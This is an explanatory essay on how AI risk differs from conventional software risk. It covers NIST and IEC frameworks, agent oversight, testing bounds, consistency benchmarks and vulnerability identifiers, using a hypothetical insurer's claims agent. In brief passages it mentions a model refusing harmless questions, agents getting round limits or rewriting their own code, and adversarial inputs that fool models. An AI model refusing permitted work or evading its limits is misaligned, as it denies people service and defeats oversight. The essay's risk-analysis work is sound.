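# How AI systems differ from conventional software in risk, and how to assess the difference

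## What software risk frameworks assume

People, or tools that people run, write the instructions in conventional software, and a programmer can read those instructions to find out why the program did what it did. Much of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's behaviour comes instead from a model, a very large set of numbers that a training process computed from data. Nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Banks, hospitals, factories and government departments have spent decades building procedures to manage the risks of conventional software. They now run AI systems as well, and have to decide whether those procedures are adequate for them.

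Specialists disagree about whether the risks of AI differ in kind from those of conventional software. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the risks of AI systems as "in many ways unique" and lists the differences in an appendix, though the appendix begins by acknowledging that the risks of ordinary software can also extend beyond a single enterprise to society. Others argue that most AI risks are familiar ones on a larger scale, since fraud, data leaks and wrong automated decisions all existed before AI. Judging between these views requires knowing what existing procedures assume.

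### Risk and the words around it

NIST defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of a harm and its severity. The International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of industrial safety (IEC, 2022) uses the same pair under the names frequency and severity. Many organisations multiply the two, so a one-in-fifty yearly chance of losing $200,000 counts as an expected loss of $4,000 a year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $4 billion gives the same figure, so the product alone doesn't distinguish between these risks. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guideline known as ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises as well as bad ones.

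Suppose a firm of 300 people pays its staff with a payroll program. The firm keeps a risk register, a list with one row for each risk. In one row, it records the risk that payroll may pay wrong amounts, rates this as unlikely but costly, and names the head of finance as the person responsible. A control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Here, the head of finance must approve any monthly total that differs from the previous one by more than five per cent. ISO notes that controls do not always have the intended effect. In this case, a tired head of finance might approve every total without checking it.

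A specification is a written statement of what a program must do. For a payroll program, it might require that hours above 40 in a week be paid at one and a half times the normal rate. A test runs the program on a case with a known answer, so 45 hours at $20 an hour should produce $950. A release is a numbered version that the maker gives to users, such as 4.2. A patch is a small later change that fixes a fault, such as 4.2.1, which restores the overtime pay that 4.2 dropped on public holidays. A permission is a rule about what a person or program may access. The payroll program may read timesheets and write payment files, but it may not open medical records.

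### Four families of framework

A risk framework is an organisation's or regulator's set procedure for finding, rating, reducing and monitoring risks. The broadest kind is enterprise risk management, which covers every risk an organisation faces, from currency swings to floods. ISO 31000 is a framework of this kind, in which an organisation sets its criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, chooses a treatment, then monitors and records the results. The COSO framework, from a committee of US accounting and finance associations, sets out a similar process for company boards and ties it more closely to strategy.

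Security frameworks are more concrete. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards, and an organisation picks the ones its systems need. An entry may be as small as a limit on failed login attempts.

Functional safety covers equipment that must act to prevent an accident, such as an emergency shutdown system or a railway signal. Its general standard, IEC 61508, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL) by how much they must reduce risk. SIL 1 requires a reduction by a factor of 10 to 100, and SIL 4 by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. In an example from IEC, a plant without protection would have a fatal accident about once in 10 years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower that to about once in 800 years, but the accident would be just as severe.

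Model risk management developed in banking. In their guidance, bank supervisors say that staff independent of a model's builders should check and monitor the quantitative models used for loans and trades.

### Six shared assumptions

The procedures in these frameworks work only if six assumptions hold, though none of the frameworks lists its assumptions at the start.

Somebody has to state a program's purpose before anyone can test whether the program meets it. In an example from IEC, a certain valve should keep a pressure vessel from rupturing by opening in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, with a risk reduction of 150. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text on IEC 61508, shows how engineers turn such a requirement into code. "The software shall trip the reactor on high pressure" becomes a choice of controller, then a named sensor on a numbered channel of a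 numbered card. Engineers then test in the reverse order, checking each level against its specification. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, which found that the specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent of them. Better specifications could have replaced those, but the study gives no guidance for a product whose uses nobody can list.

The same study traced another 20 per cent of the incidents to changes made after the system had gone into service, and most change control procedures exist for that reason. Change control is the rule that people alter a system only through recorded, reviewed and approved changes. Under NIST's catalogue, an organisation documents a baseline configuration, tests and approves each change to it, and keeps earlier versions so that it can go back. The rule is stricter in functional safety, where, as Lundteigen explains, changing one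 setpoint may require the team to return to the original hazard analysis. Change control works only if behaviour stays fixed between releases, so that an approval given in March still describes the system in May. The frameworks treat drift as an exception that a comparison with the baseline will reveal, and NIST's catalogue has organisations search for unauthorised changes.

When software fails, the frameworks assume that an engineer can find the lines of code responsible and patch them. They assume this even of faults that stay hidden for years until an unusual condition triggers them. Software faults are "systematic" in functional safety terms. NewTec's *IEC 61508*, an engineering firm's guide to the standard, calls such errors deterministic, meaning that the same conditions produce the same failure, and only a change to the design or the process behind it removes the failure. When NIST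 revised its catalogue in August 2025, it added a control for root cause analysis, under which an organisation finds out why an update failed and carries out a plan to correct it. The revision also acknowledges that releasing a patch quickly gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw but leaves less time for testing, so the patch may break something else.

Permissions are based on the principle of least privilege. In NIST's catalogue, a user, or a process acting for a user, gets only the access that the assigned task needs. Other entries call for preventing chosen programs from running with greater rights than the person who started them, and for logging the use of powerful functions. These controls assume that a program acts only within its permissions. Less obviously, they also assume that its code limits it to a small, routine part of what those permissions allow. A payroll program that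 can write payment files could in principle pay anyone any amount, but in practice it writes the payments that its code computes.

Frameworks also assume that someone can identify who would be harmed. ISO asks organisations to consider their stakeholders, the people and organisations that a decision can affect, and an entry in a risk register makes little sense without an idea of who would be harmed. For the payroll program, the stakeholders are 300 employees, the firm and the tax office. This assumption is the weakest of the six even for conventional software, as NIST acknowledges at the start of its appendix. For example, a flaw in a widely used operating system harms people whom no single register lists.

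Finally, the frameworks use past losses to help estimate future ones. Lundteigen describes how plants do this. Staff record every failure of a safety device, an expert classifies the failures, and the plant regularly recalculates how likely the device is to fail when needed. If the figure has risen above the target, the plant tests the device more often or considers replacing it. The method works because the valves a plant uses next year will closely resemble those it uses this year. ISO also accepts subjective estimates of likelihood, so an organisation can fill in its register without loss data, but it then has much less to check the estimates against.

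The frameworks depend on these assumptions to different degrees. ISO 31000 requires so little that it could still apply if most of them failed, but it also gives little specific help. IEC 61508 depends on nearly all six. Lundteigen recounts that before the 1980s, simple electrical relays ran the safety logic in industrial plants. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected, much as critics of AI do now, that software was harder to understand and verify, that its faults could stay hidden, and that people could alter it too easily. Industry responded with IEC 61508, first published in 1998, which discourages programming constructs that are hard to verify and highly recommends certified tools.

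That precedent favours those who expect the frameworks to adapt again, but the earlier adaptation worked by keeping safety software simple and readable, and a large model is neither. Lundteigen reads the current (2010) edition of the standard as ruling out AI, because a trained system's specification is implicit in its data and reviewers cannot check it as they check code. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, reports the wording more exactly. The standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. *Desirable properties of software*, on the same blog, gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date for a new edition.

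### How developers make an AI system and put it to use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. The model contains layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little so that it does better. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Up to this point, nobody has written a rule such as "overtime earns time and a half". If the finished model applies that rule, it does so because of patterns spread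 across its weights.

The fourth stage, system integration, turns the model into something people can use. An AI system is a model together with the code, data, tools and permissions around it. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is an AI system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other programs. The surrounding code is conventional software, and the older methods still apply to it. It may include filters that block harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding", extra software that lets the model plan ahead and act on the world. Deployment follows, then monitoring and updates. Different companies may handle different stages, and a retailer's customer-service chatbot may well run on another firm's model. The organisation that keeps the risk register often controls only what the system may reach, who uses it, and who checks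 its work.

Much of what people attribute to "the AI" depends on those outer layers. Suppose the payroll firm uses one model in two systems. The first is a drafting assistant that suggests replies to questions about pay. It has no tools, and a clerk reads every draft before sending it. The second is an agent whose goal is to close the month's accounts. The surrounding code sends the model that goal and the state of the accounts, carries out the action the model requests, and returns the outcome as the model's next input. This loop repeats until the accounts close or something stops it. Although both systems use the same weights, a confused answer from the agent can move money, while one from the assistant wastes a minute of the clerk's time.

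An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions with tools. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. Leaving oversight out is more useful, because an organisation can vary it. For example, a firm could require a signature for every payment or only for those above $10,000. The agent would be the same, but it would have more autonomy in the second case.

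Memory works in a similar way. Usually, a model's weights do not change while people use it, and it keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. It appears to remember because the surrounding code stores notes in a file or database and copies them into later inputs. Code and permissions determine who may read those notes, how long they last and whether an outsider can tamper with them.

The model still matters because its training largely determines whether it can keep a forty-step task on course, and a weak model accomplishes little even in a permissive loop. But someone who rates only the model will miss cases where the risk rises because a colleague connected one more tool to the same model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who study extreme risks in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the same position that a system's effects depend on what it can do, which actions it may take, who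 uses it and what safeguards surround it. The register entry should therefore describe the whole arrangement, which is what strains the six assumptions.

| Assumption | Property of AI that strains it |
|---|---|
| Someone states the purpose in advance | A general-purpose model serves uses that its developer did not choose, and training data stand in for much of the specification |
| Behaviour stays fixed between releases | Providers update models, stored memory builds up, and some systems can alter their own instructions, tools or code |
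| People can trace a fault and patch it | Behaviour lies in learned weights, where no single line holds the fault, and retraining can disturb other behaviour |
| The program acts only within its permissions | An agent chooses its own steps, and may combine permitted actions in ways nobody foresaw or find a way round a limit |
| Harm falls on identifiable parties | One model can serve millions of people at once, and some effects, such as a loss of trust in recordings, spread through society |
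| Past losses inform future ones | Capabilities change quickly, partly because AI helps to build its successors, so loss records describe weaker systems |

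## How to tell a new risk from a familiar one

A control can still work when one of the assumptions behind it has weakened. An organisation that treats every weakened assumption as a new risk will write new procedures for problems its existing ones already cover, but if it never treats one as a new risk, it will keep running controls that no longer protect anybody.

### The rebuttable presumption

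In 2021, after Congress had directed NIST to write a voluntary risk framework for AI, NIST asked the public what should go into it. Andrew Grotto of Stanford University, a former White House director of cybersecurity policy, replied with Falco and Maifeld-Carucci of Johns Hopkins University. Their *Response to “Request for Information”* proposed a "rebuttable presumption", a term from law, under which NIST would treat each AI risk as a continuation of the risks that other digital technology already carries, unless there is proof to the contrary.

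The proposal also says that when AI exposes a weakness in an existing law, standard or guideline, standard-setters should first try to repair that rule, preferably in a way that improves it for conventional software too. They should write a new rule "if and only if" the repair proves intractable, and the new rule should fit with the old ones. AI systems will run beside and inside conventional systems for the foreseeable future, so a separate AI procedure would divide the management of what is often a single product. Grotto and colleagues thought the European Commission's draft AI Act made this mistake. It required data sets to be "free of errors and complete" without explaining how a company could show that, and it had no obvious connection to Europe's existing data protection and security laws.

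They did expect NIST to find substantial gaps, and they separated those that come from AI's unique attributes from risks that AI compounds by changing their scale or scope. The first group includes the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions, the blurred line between customer and vendor, and the liability questions that arise when one party owns the data and another the algorithm. These might require new classifications and new ways of measuring. The second group includes job losses, automated weapons, privacy and cybersecurity. Size does not affect the grouping, so a type of fraud that used to cost banks $1 million a year is still a compounded risk if AI raises that to $1 billion.

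Grotto gave further examples in Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), an article about the proposal. Biased credit scores harmed people long before lenders used AI, and courts already have rules on liability for automated systems, though those rules may need updating for self-driving cars. The article also describes a case in which the presumption looks weak. Security teams catalogue flaws in conventional software and rate their severity so users know which patches to install. But slightly distorted pictures can fool an image-recognition model because of how it learned to recognise images, so there may be no separate flaw to patch.

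The proposal doesn't specify who has to prove that a risk is new, or how much evidence is enough. This matters most for harms that have never happened, because there are no loss records to use as evidence. For those harms, the presumption can delay any new rule until after the first loss. The delay is a minor problem if the harm is a misdirected email, but a much more serious one if the harm is irreversible.

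### What NIST counted as new or increased

Appendix B of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, published in January 2023, lists 14 risks as "new or increased" compared with those of traditional software. They fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks in NIST's list |
|---|---|
| Data | Data may misrepresent the setting where people use the system; the system depends on large and complex data; data may go stale or lose their original context |
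| Change | Changes during training may fundamentally alter performance; drift may call for more frequent maintenance |
| Scale and opacity | Systems may contain billions or trillions of decision points; pre-trained models add statistical uncertainty; emergent properties make failures harder to predict; systems are opaque and results hard to reproduce; people can predict or detect side effects only statistically |
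| Testing | Standards for testing and documentation are immature; developers struggle to test regularly or to know what to test |
| Costs to others | AI can combine personal data in ways that reduce privacy; computing has environmental costs |

Drift here means that the data or the world has changed since training, so the model fits less well. Emergent properties are abilities or behaviours that appear in large models although nobody designed them.

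NIST calls the 14 entries "new or increased" but does not say which are which. It words at least six of them as comparisons, such as "more frequent maintenance" and "increased opacity", and most of those would be compounded risks under Grotto and colleagues' distinction. The entries in the testing group are more likely to be new. NIST states that developers cannot document AI work to the standard of traditional engineering "for all but the simplest of cases", which suggests that doing more of the usual documentation would not be enough.

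NIST also lists problems that earlier guidance could not handle, including harmful bias, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), attacks that work only on learned models, and models trained in one domain and adapted for another. Yet the same appendix recommends NIST's existing cybersecurity and privacy frameworks for the parts of AI risk that they cover. Its practical advice is closer to Grotto's, even though people cite the appendix as evidence that AI is different.

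The list does not mention agents or systems that modify themselves. The nearest entries concern drift and changes during training, and neither describes a deployed system that rewrites its own instructions. No entry covers what a system might do with its permissions, probably because few AI systems had tools when NIST wrote the list. A company could therefore assess an agent against all 14 entries without considering whether it can spend money. Apart from the environmental impact of computing, the entries also leave out effects on society as a whole, because NIST treats those as something AI shares with conventional software.

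NIST has since extended the framework with profiles, which are supplements for a particular technology or sector. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, NIST released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026. The page also says that NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework.

### The case for treating some systems differently

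Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to the same 2021 request as Grotto, but they asked NIST to keep its attention on harms at the scale of society, including "global catastrophic risks". UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) supported the draft of Appendix B and endorsed a passage in the draft saying that developers should safely halt work on a system that presents catastrophic risks until they have reduced those risks enough. It objected to NIST's references to a system's "intended use" in the singular, because a general-purpose model has many uses and a reviewer who considers only one will miss risks in the others.

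The Berkeley group makes its fullest argument in its draft guidance for NIST, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). The guidance argues that the most advanced general-purpose systems often have "qualitatively distinct properties compared to narrower AI systems". For example, many sectors can use the same system, so a single weakness may cause failures in all of them at once.

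An ordinary risk register would miss the chance of many firms failing together. Suppose ten firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten rely on one model and its failure would cause a serious failure at every firm, the chance is 1 in 100. Each firm's register would show 1 per cent in both cases.

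Barrett and colleagues propose adding a profile to NIST's framework, a modest remedy compared with the danger they describe. One of their criteria is that guidance must fit into the enterprise risk management that businesses already practise. They sort AI systems into a few large general-purpose models, narrower applications built on those models, and many small stand-alone systems. The extra guidance would apply mainly to the large models, in small part to the applications, and not to the stand-alone systems. Developers of the large models would look for risks both before and after training. They would also increase computing power by no more than about three times between rounds of testing, so that testers could catch emergent abilities early.

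In the same guidance, Barrett and colleagues suggest treating three attributes as high-risk factors. The first is a system's potential to improve its own capabilities recursively by modifying its algorithms or architecture. The second is adaptation during use, which users exploited in 2016 to manipulate Microsoft's Tay chatbot. The third is a channel to the outside world, such as the ability to submit web forms. On self-improvement, they quote DeepMind's warning, in a paper about its code-writing system AlphaCode, that coding ability could lead to systems that write and improve themselves. They recommend that NIST consider ways to measure this potential, but acknowledge that the idea might need more research first.

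### What the 2026 filings on agents asked for

NIST issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* on 8 January 2026. According to the American National Standards Institute's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), NIST acknowledges that agents share some weaknesses with other software, such as flaws in how a system checks its users' identity.

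More than 80 substantive replies arrived in March. In June, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a US research organisation. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing documents. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and others asked for supplements on agents to the AI RMF, the SP 800-53 catalogue and related documents, and opposed a parallel framework.

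Yet the filings also described agents as "categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots". The usual reason was a combination of four properties: an agent's reasoning does not always give the same output for the same input, it acts with delegated authority, it keeps a memory, and it takes many steps on its own at machine speed. Conventional software has most of these properties separately, so the case for a new category depends on the combination. A share-trading program, for example, acts at machine speed, and a payroll program has delegated authority. Boston Consulting Group argued in its filing that security used to depend on what a model can generate and now depends on what a system has permission to execute.

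The two positions are compatible because one is about agents and the other is about the rules that govern them. SP 800-53 already has separate controls for staff, buildings and programs, which differ from one another at least as much as an agent differs from a program. Agents could be another category. It would fit the requests that Wallsten and Oh Lam found most often, which include narrow access rights, credentials for each agent, monitoring that lets staff reverse an agent's actions, and ordinary code outside the model that enforces limits. Anthropic and Microsoft also pointed out that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The positions would conflict only if someone tried to adapt an important control to agents and failed.

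The filings are weaker evidence on whether the repairs will work, because the filers chose to reply and many sell agents or security products, or already comply with the frameworks they want to keep. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST adopts one firm's design for agent credentials, that firm gains a lasting advantage, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to turn voluntary standards into requirements. Researchers at Princeton, who were less reassuring than most filers, argued that critical infrastructure needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability and contrasted this with the performance of current agents.

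US agencies have since combined the two positions in much the same way. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November notice, describes "unique challenges" in handling AI incidents and lists an update of the existing incident guidelines among its next steps. The OCC (2026), a bank regulator, tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category.

### A procedure for one control at a time

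Grotto and colleagues were advising a national standards body, but an organisation can take the same steps in the same order for each control in its own register.

1. Name the control. Write down who does what, when, and to which records. "Human oversight" is too vague for anyone to tell whether it has failed.
2. Name its assumption. Ask what has to be true of the software for this control to reduce the harm.
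3. Ask whether the AI system breaks the assumption. Look at the tools, memory and permissions as well as the model.
4. Try a repair. Change the control's limit, frequency or position in the process, then check what the repair costs and whether it works.
5. Record the result as same, amplified or new, with the date and the reason.

A risk is the same if the assumption behind the existing control still holds and the control protects people as well as before. It is amplified if the control works again after a repair, even an expensive one. It is new if no affordable repair restores the protection and the organisation needs a different kind of control. This classification applies to one control in one system, and connecting another tool to the system can change it.

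The evidence needed to treat a risk as new should depend on the stakes. If the harm is small and reversible, an organisation can presume that the risk is familiar until it finds evidence otherwise in its own records. If the worst outcome is severe and permanent, a credible account of how the existing control would fail should be enough to treat the risk as new.

Because the procedure starts from existing controls, it can miss harms that nobody has thought of. An organisation therefore also has to list what the system could do and look for harms that no control addresses. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers identify possible uses and misuses beyond the ones they intended.

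### An insurer replaces its claims program

A hypothetical insurer handles 2 million claims a year, or about 5,500 a day. Its old program reads the fixed fields of a claim form and applies written rules. For example, it pays for a broken windscreen if the policy covers glass and the invoice is under $1,000. It sends claimants one of 60 standard letters and passes any claim outside its rules to an employee.

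The insurer replaces this program with an agent built on a general-purpose model rented from an outside provider. The agent reads the whole claim, including free text, photographs and invoices. It writes to claimants to request missing documents or explain a decision, and it pays up to $5,000 without anyone's approval. Staff still approve larger payments. In Barrett and colleagues' scheme, the agent is an application built on a large model, and it has one of their high-risk factors because it can send messages to the outside world.

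Some controls carry over. Before any payment goes out, ordinary code in the payment system checks that the policy was in force on the day of the accident. The agent cannot skip that check, so the insurer records the risk of paying on a lapsed policy as unchanged.

The control on letters is harder to apply to the agent. The insurer's lawyers approve each of the 60 standard letters before the program may use it, so that no letter refuses a claim without giving a reason or promises cover that the policy excludes. This control depends on the letters being written in advance. The agent writes each letter for one claimant, so the lawyers have nothing to approve beforehand.

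One fix is for the lawyers to read every letter. At one letter per claim and two minutes per letter, that would take about 67,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of some 40 lawyers. Another is for them to read a random sample after the letters have gone out. Suppose one letter in 1,000 makes a false promise, which would match the lower end of the Princeton researchers' reliability range and mean 2,000 such letters a year. If the lawyers read 400 letters a month, they have about a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰) of seeing at least one bad letter in a given month. To raise that to 95 per cent, they would have to read about 3,000 a month, which would take 100 hours. The insurer could afford that, but the claimants would already have their letters, and some would have acted on them.

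A third repair keeps the lawyers' approval but limits it to standard paragraphs for the decision, the amount, the reason and the right to complain. Ordinary code inserts these paragraphs unchanged, and the agent writes only the rest. The control then works again for the sentences with the most legal weight, though claimants get a less personal explanation. The insurer records this part of the risk as amplified.

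The agent's own sentences are still a problem. The agent might add that the remaining money should arrive soon, just below an approved paragraph that refuses half of the claim. Lawyers cannot approve a sentence before it is written, however many hours they spend, so this part of the risk is new. The insurer needs another kind of control, perhaps a second program that reads each letter before it is sent and holds back the doubtful ones. That program would make mistakes too, and someone would have to measure how often. The insurer could avoid this risk by allowing the agent no free text, but it would then be paying for an agent that chooses among standard letters, much as the old program did.

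## Testing behaviour that was learned, not written

The insurer can only find out how often its agent makes false promises by running it on claims and reading its output. With the old program, staff could also read the rules. If that program paid for a windscreen it should have refused, a programmer could find the line that compares the invoice with the $1,000 limit, see that someone had typed $10,000, and correct it. The agent has no such line, because its handling of windscreens is spread across its weights.

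The agent has no complete specification either. The insurer can write a rule against promising cover that the policy excludes, but there are countless ways to phrase such a promise, so someone has to judge each letter.

The same claim may also produce different letters on different days. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the surrounding code usually picks one of the more likely options at random. An early pick can change the rest of the letter. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, repeating each problem five times. When the models gave no explanation, they changed their answer about 0.7 times per problem on average. A developer can reduce this variation by always taking the most likely word, but two claimants who describe the same accident in different words may still get different decisions.

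Most of the other differences between AI systems and conventional software arise because AI behaviour is learned, not written. A reviewer can approve a change to code by reading the lines that changed, but comparing a model's old and new weights shows only different numbers. Some abilities are discovered only after release because nobody wrote them down. An agent's permissions matter more because no written routine limits it to a small part of what they allow. Effects on society are a partial exception, since they depend largely on how many people use a system. For the other differences, assessors have to use testing to find out much of what they could learn about conventional software by reading its code.

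### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the insurer runs the agent on 3,000 randomly chosen claims, and its lawyers read all 3,000 letters without finding a false promise. The agent could still make such promises at some rate *p*. The chance that one letter is clean is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* letters in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits the result reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

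(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 clean tests the bound is 1 in 1,000, or about 2,000 false promises in 2 million claims. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot show that.

The test still lets the insurer rule out 20,000 false promises a year, because an agent that failed once in 100 letters would almost certainly have failed during the test. To lower the bound to 20 a year, the lawyers would have to read 300,000 letters without finding a false promise, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes a letter. A single false promise among the original 3,000 letters would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 3,200 a year.

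### When the bound lapses

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent random draws from the claims the agent will handle. If the insurer takes 300 claims and rewords each one ten times, the 3,000 resulting letters provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent claims would. Last year's claims may also differ from next year's. A hailstorm could bring in 40,000 claims for dented roofs, a kind of damage that appeared only twice in the test.

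Small differences can matter as well. In *Wrong and More Confident*, adding a red herring to the economics problems cut the models' accuracy from 55 to 44 per cent. Someone who tested the models only on the clean versions would have underestimated how often they failed on problems with a distraction. Real claims are full of distractions, such as a paragraph about the claimant's holiday. The insurer can partly deal with this by sampling letters after launch and recalculating the bound from recent claims.

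Sampling helps much less when someone is deliberately looking for failures. A claimant who tries 50 wordings until the agent promises money is choosing inputs that a random sample of claims would probably miss. If one odd phrase always produced a false promise but appeared in only one ordinary claim in a million, the agent would pass almost any random test. Yet anyone who knew the phrase could use it every time and share it online.

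*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) treats an acceptable error rate as a kind of security policy, which an attacker can break by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. It describes a T-shirt whose printed pattern stopped two popular image-recognition models from detecting its wearer. Ordinary street photographs would almost never contain that pattern, so testing the models on a random sample of them would not have revealed the weakness.

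An organisation can hire people to search for such inputs before attackers do. If they find nothing, the 3/*n* formula does not apply, because the result depends on their skill and how long they searched. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

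### Right once and right every time

Most published test scores give the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer correctly over repeated tries. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave all 544 questions to 18 models, six times each, and calculated two further scores for each family. Both scores are based on 16 tries, four at each question. The ceiling is the chance that a model gets at least one try right, and the floor is the chance that it gets all 16 right.

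| Model | Single try | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries, but their floors averaged 86 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than 7 points on single tries but by 29 points on their floors. About 4 of those 29 points come from Opus refusing to answer harmless questions.

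If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. The insurer could catch many of the occasional errors by running each claim twice and holding back any letter where the two decisions differ. This check would not catch an error that the agent repeats on both runs.

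Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. The exam therefore concentrates on weak spots, and the 86 per cent is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday work. Individual human raters, working without tools, answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions in the final set correctly, below the best models' single-try scores. The researchers did not test whether people would answer correctly on all 16 tries.

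People and models also tend to fail on different kinds of question. Human raters did worst on logic and arithmetic and best on pictures, while the models showed the reverse order. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time did little to reduce them. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its floor fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision. In 40 per cent of failures, the model's answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one. An insurer whose agent reads photographs of damage should therefore test that skill separately, because its reviewers may not notice when the agent reports four broken tiles and the picture shows five.

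Assurance means having good grounds for confidence that a system will do what its users need. Anyone who relies on a model needs to know how badly it can perform, particularly on tasks with many steps, where an early error can spoil the later ones. The model's best performance matters more to someone who worries about misuse, because a criminal who wants working attack code can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. A high score on a difficult test is therefore a reason for caution about misuse, but weak evidence that the model can be trusted with 2 million routine claims.

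### Flaws without patches

Testing never finds every flaw, so software makers also depend on outsiders to report flaws after release. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed security flaw its own identifier. The US non-profit MITRE has run it since 1999, and it now has more than 300,000 entries, according to Rijo's *CVE* (2026). Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, many of the organisations that assign identifiers supply the affected products.

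An identifier lets people fix a flaw without understanding it. In an example from Spring and colleagues, a scanner finds that a web server runs version 2.2.31 of Apache, a common server program. A lookup links that version to CVE-2017-9788, and the owner installs a newer version. In US government rules that require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which includes only flaws with a CVE identifier.

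This routine still works for the conventional code around a model. In October 2026, GitLab used an ordinary update to fix a flaw in its AI Gateway that was rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Abdullahi (2026), in *GitLab Patches 9.9-Rated AI Gateway Flaw Allowing Command Execution*, reported that the flaw let logged-in users escape a restricted environment and run commands on customers' own systems.

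Spring and colleagues at the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, asked what would happen if flaws in models were given identifiers as software flaws are. They first considered gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights during training. Attackers can craft inputs that force classifiers trained this way to give a wrong answer. This flaw scored 10.0, the maximum severity, on the usual formula because many products use the method and the worst case includes a car crash. The entry would have stayed open indefinitely, because nobody knew how to fix the flaw and no company owns gradient descent, so no supplier would be responsible for the repair.

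An identifier for a single model would be more practical. For the T-shirt, the accompanying advice to operators could be to switch to infrared cameras or require uniforms. Both are mitigations, which reduce the harm but leave the flaw in place. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation, but they mention one case that favours patching, in which Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID software, by improving the models. Retraining can therefore repair a model, but the owner then has to test its other behaviour again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in an early report that patches for models often fix a flaw only partly and can make the system perform worse. It expected more responsibility for security to move from vendors to users.

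Some specialists think that models rarely need CVE identifiers. In a draft guide described in CVE Board minutes, the program's AI working group stressed that most issues arise in applications rather than in models. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for AI, takes the same view. This view fits the presumption that AI risks are familiar, and it suits flaws like GitLab's. But CVE covers security breaches. If the insurer's agent refused valid claims from people who write in poor English, no data would leak and no intruder would get in, so the flaw would probably not qualify for an identifier.

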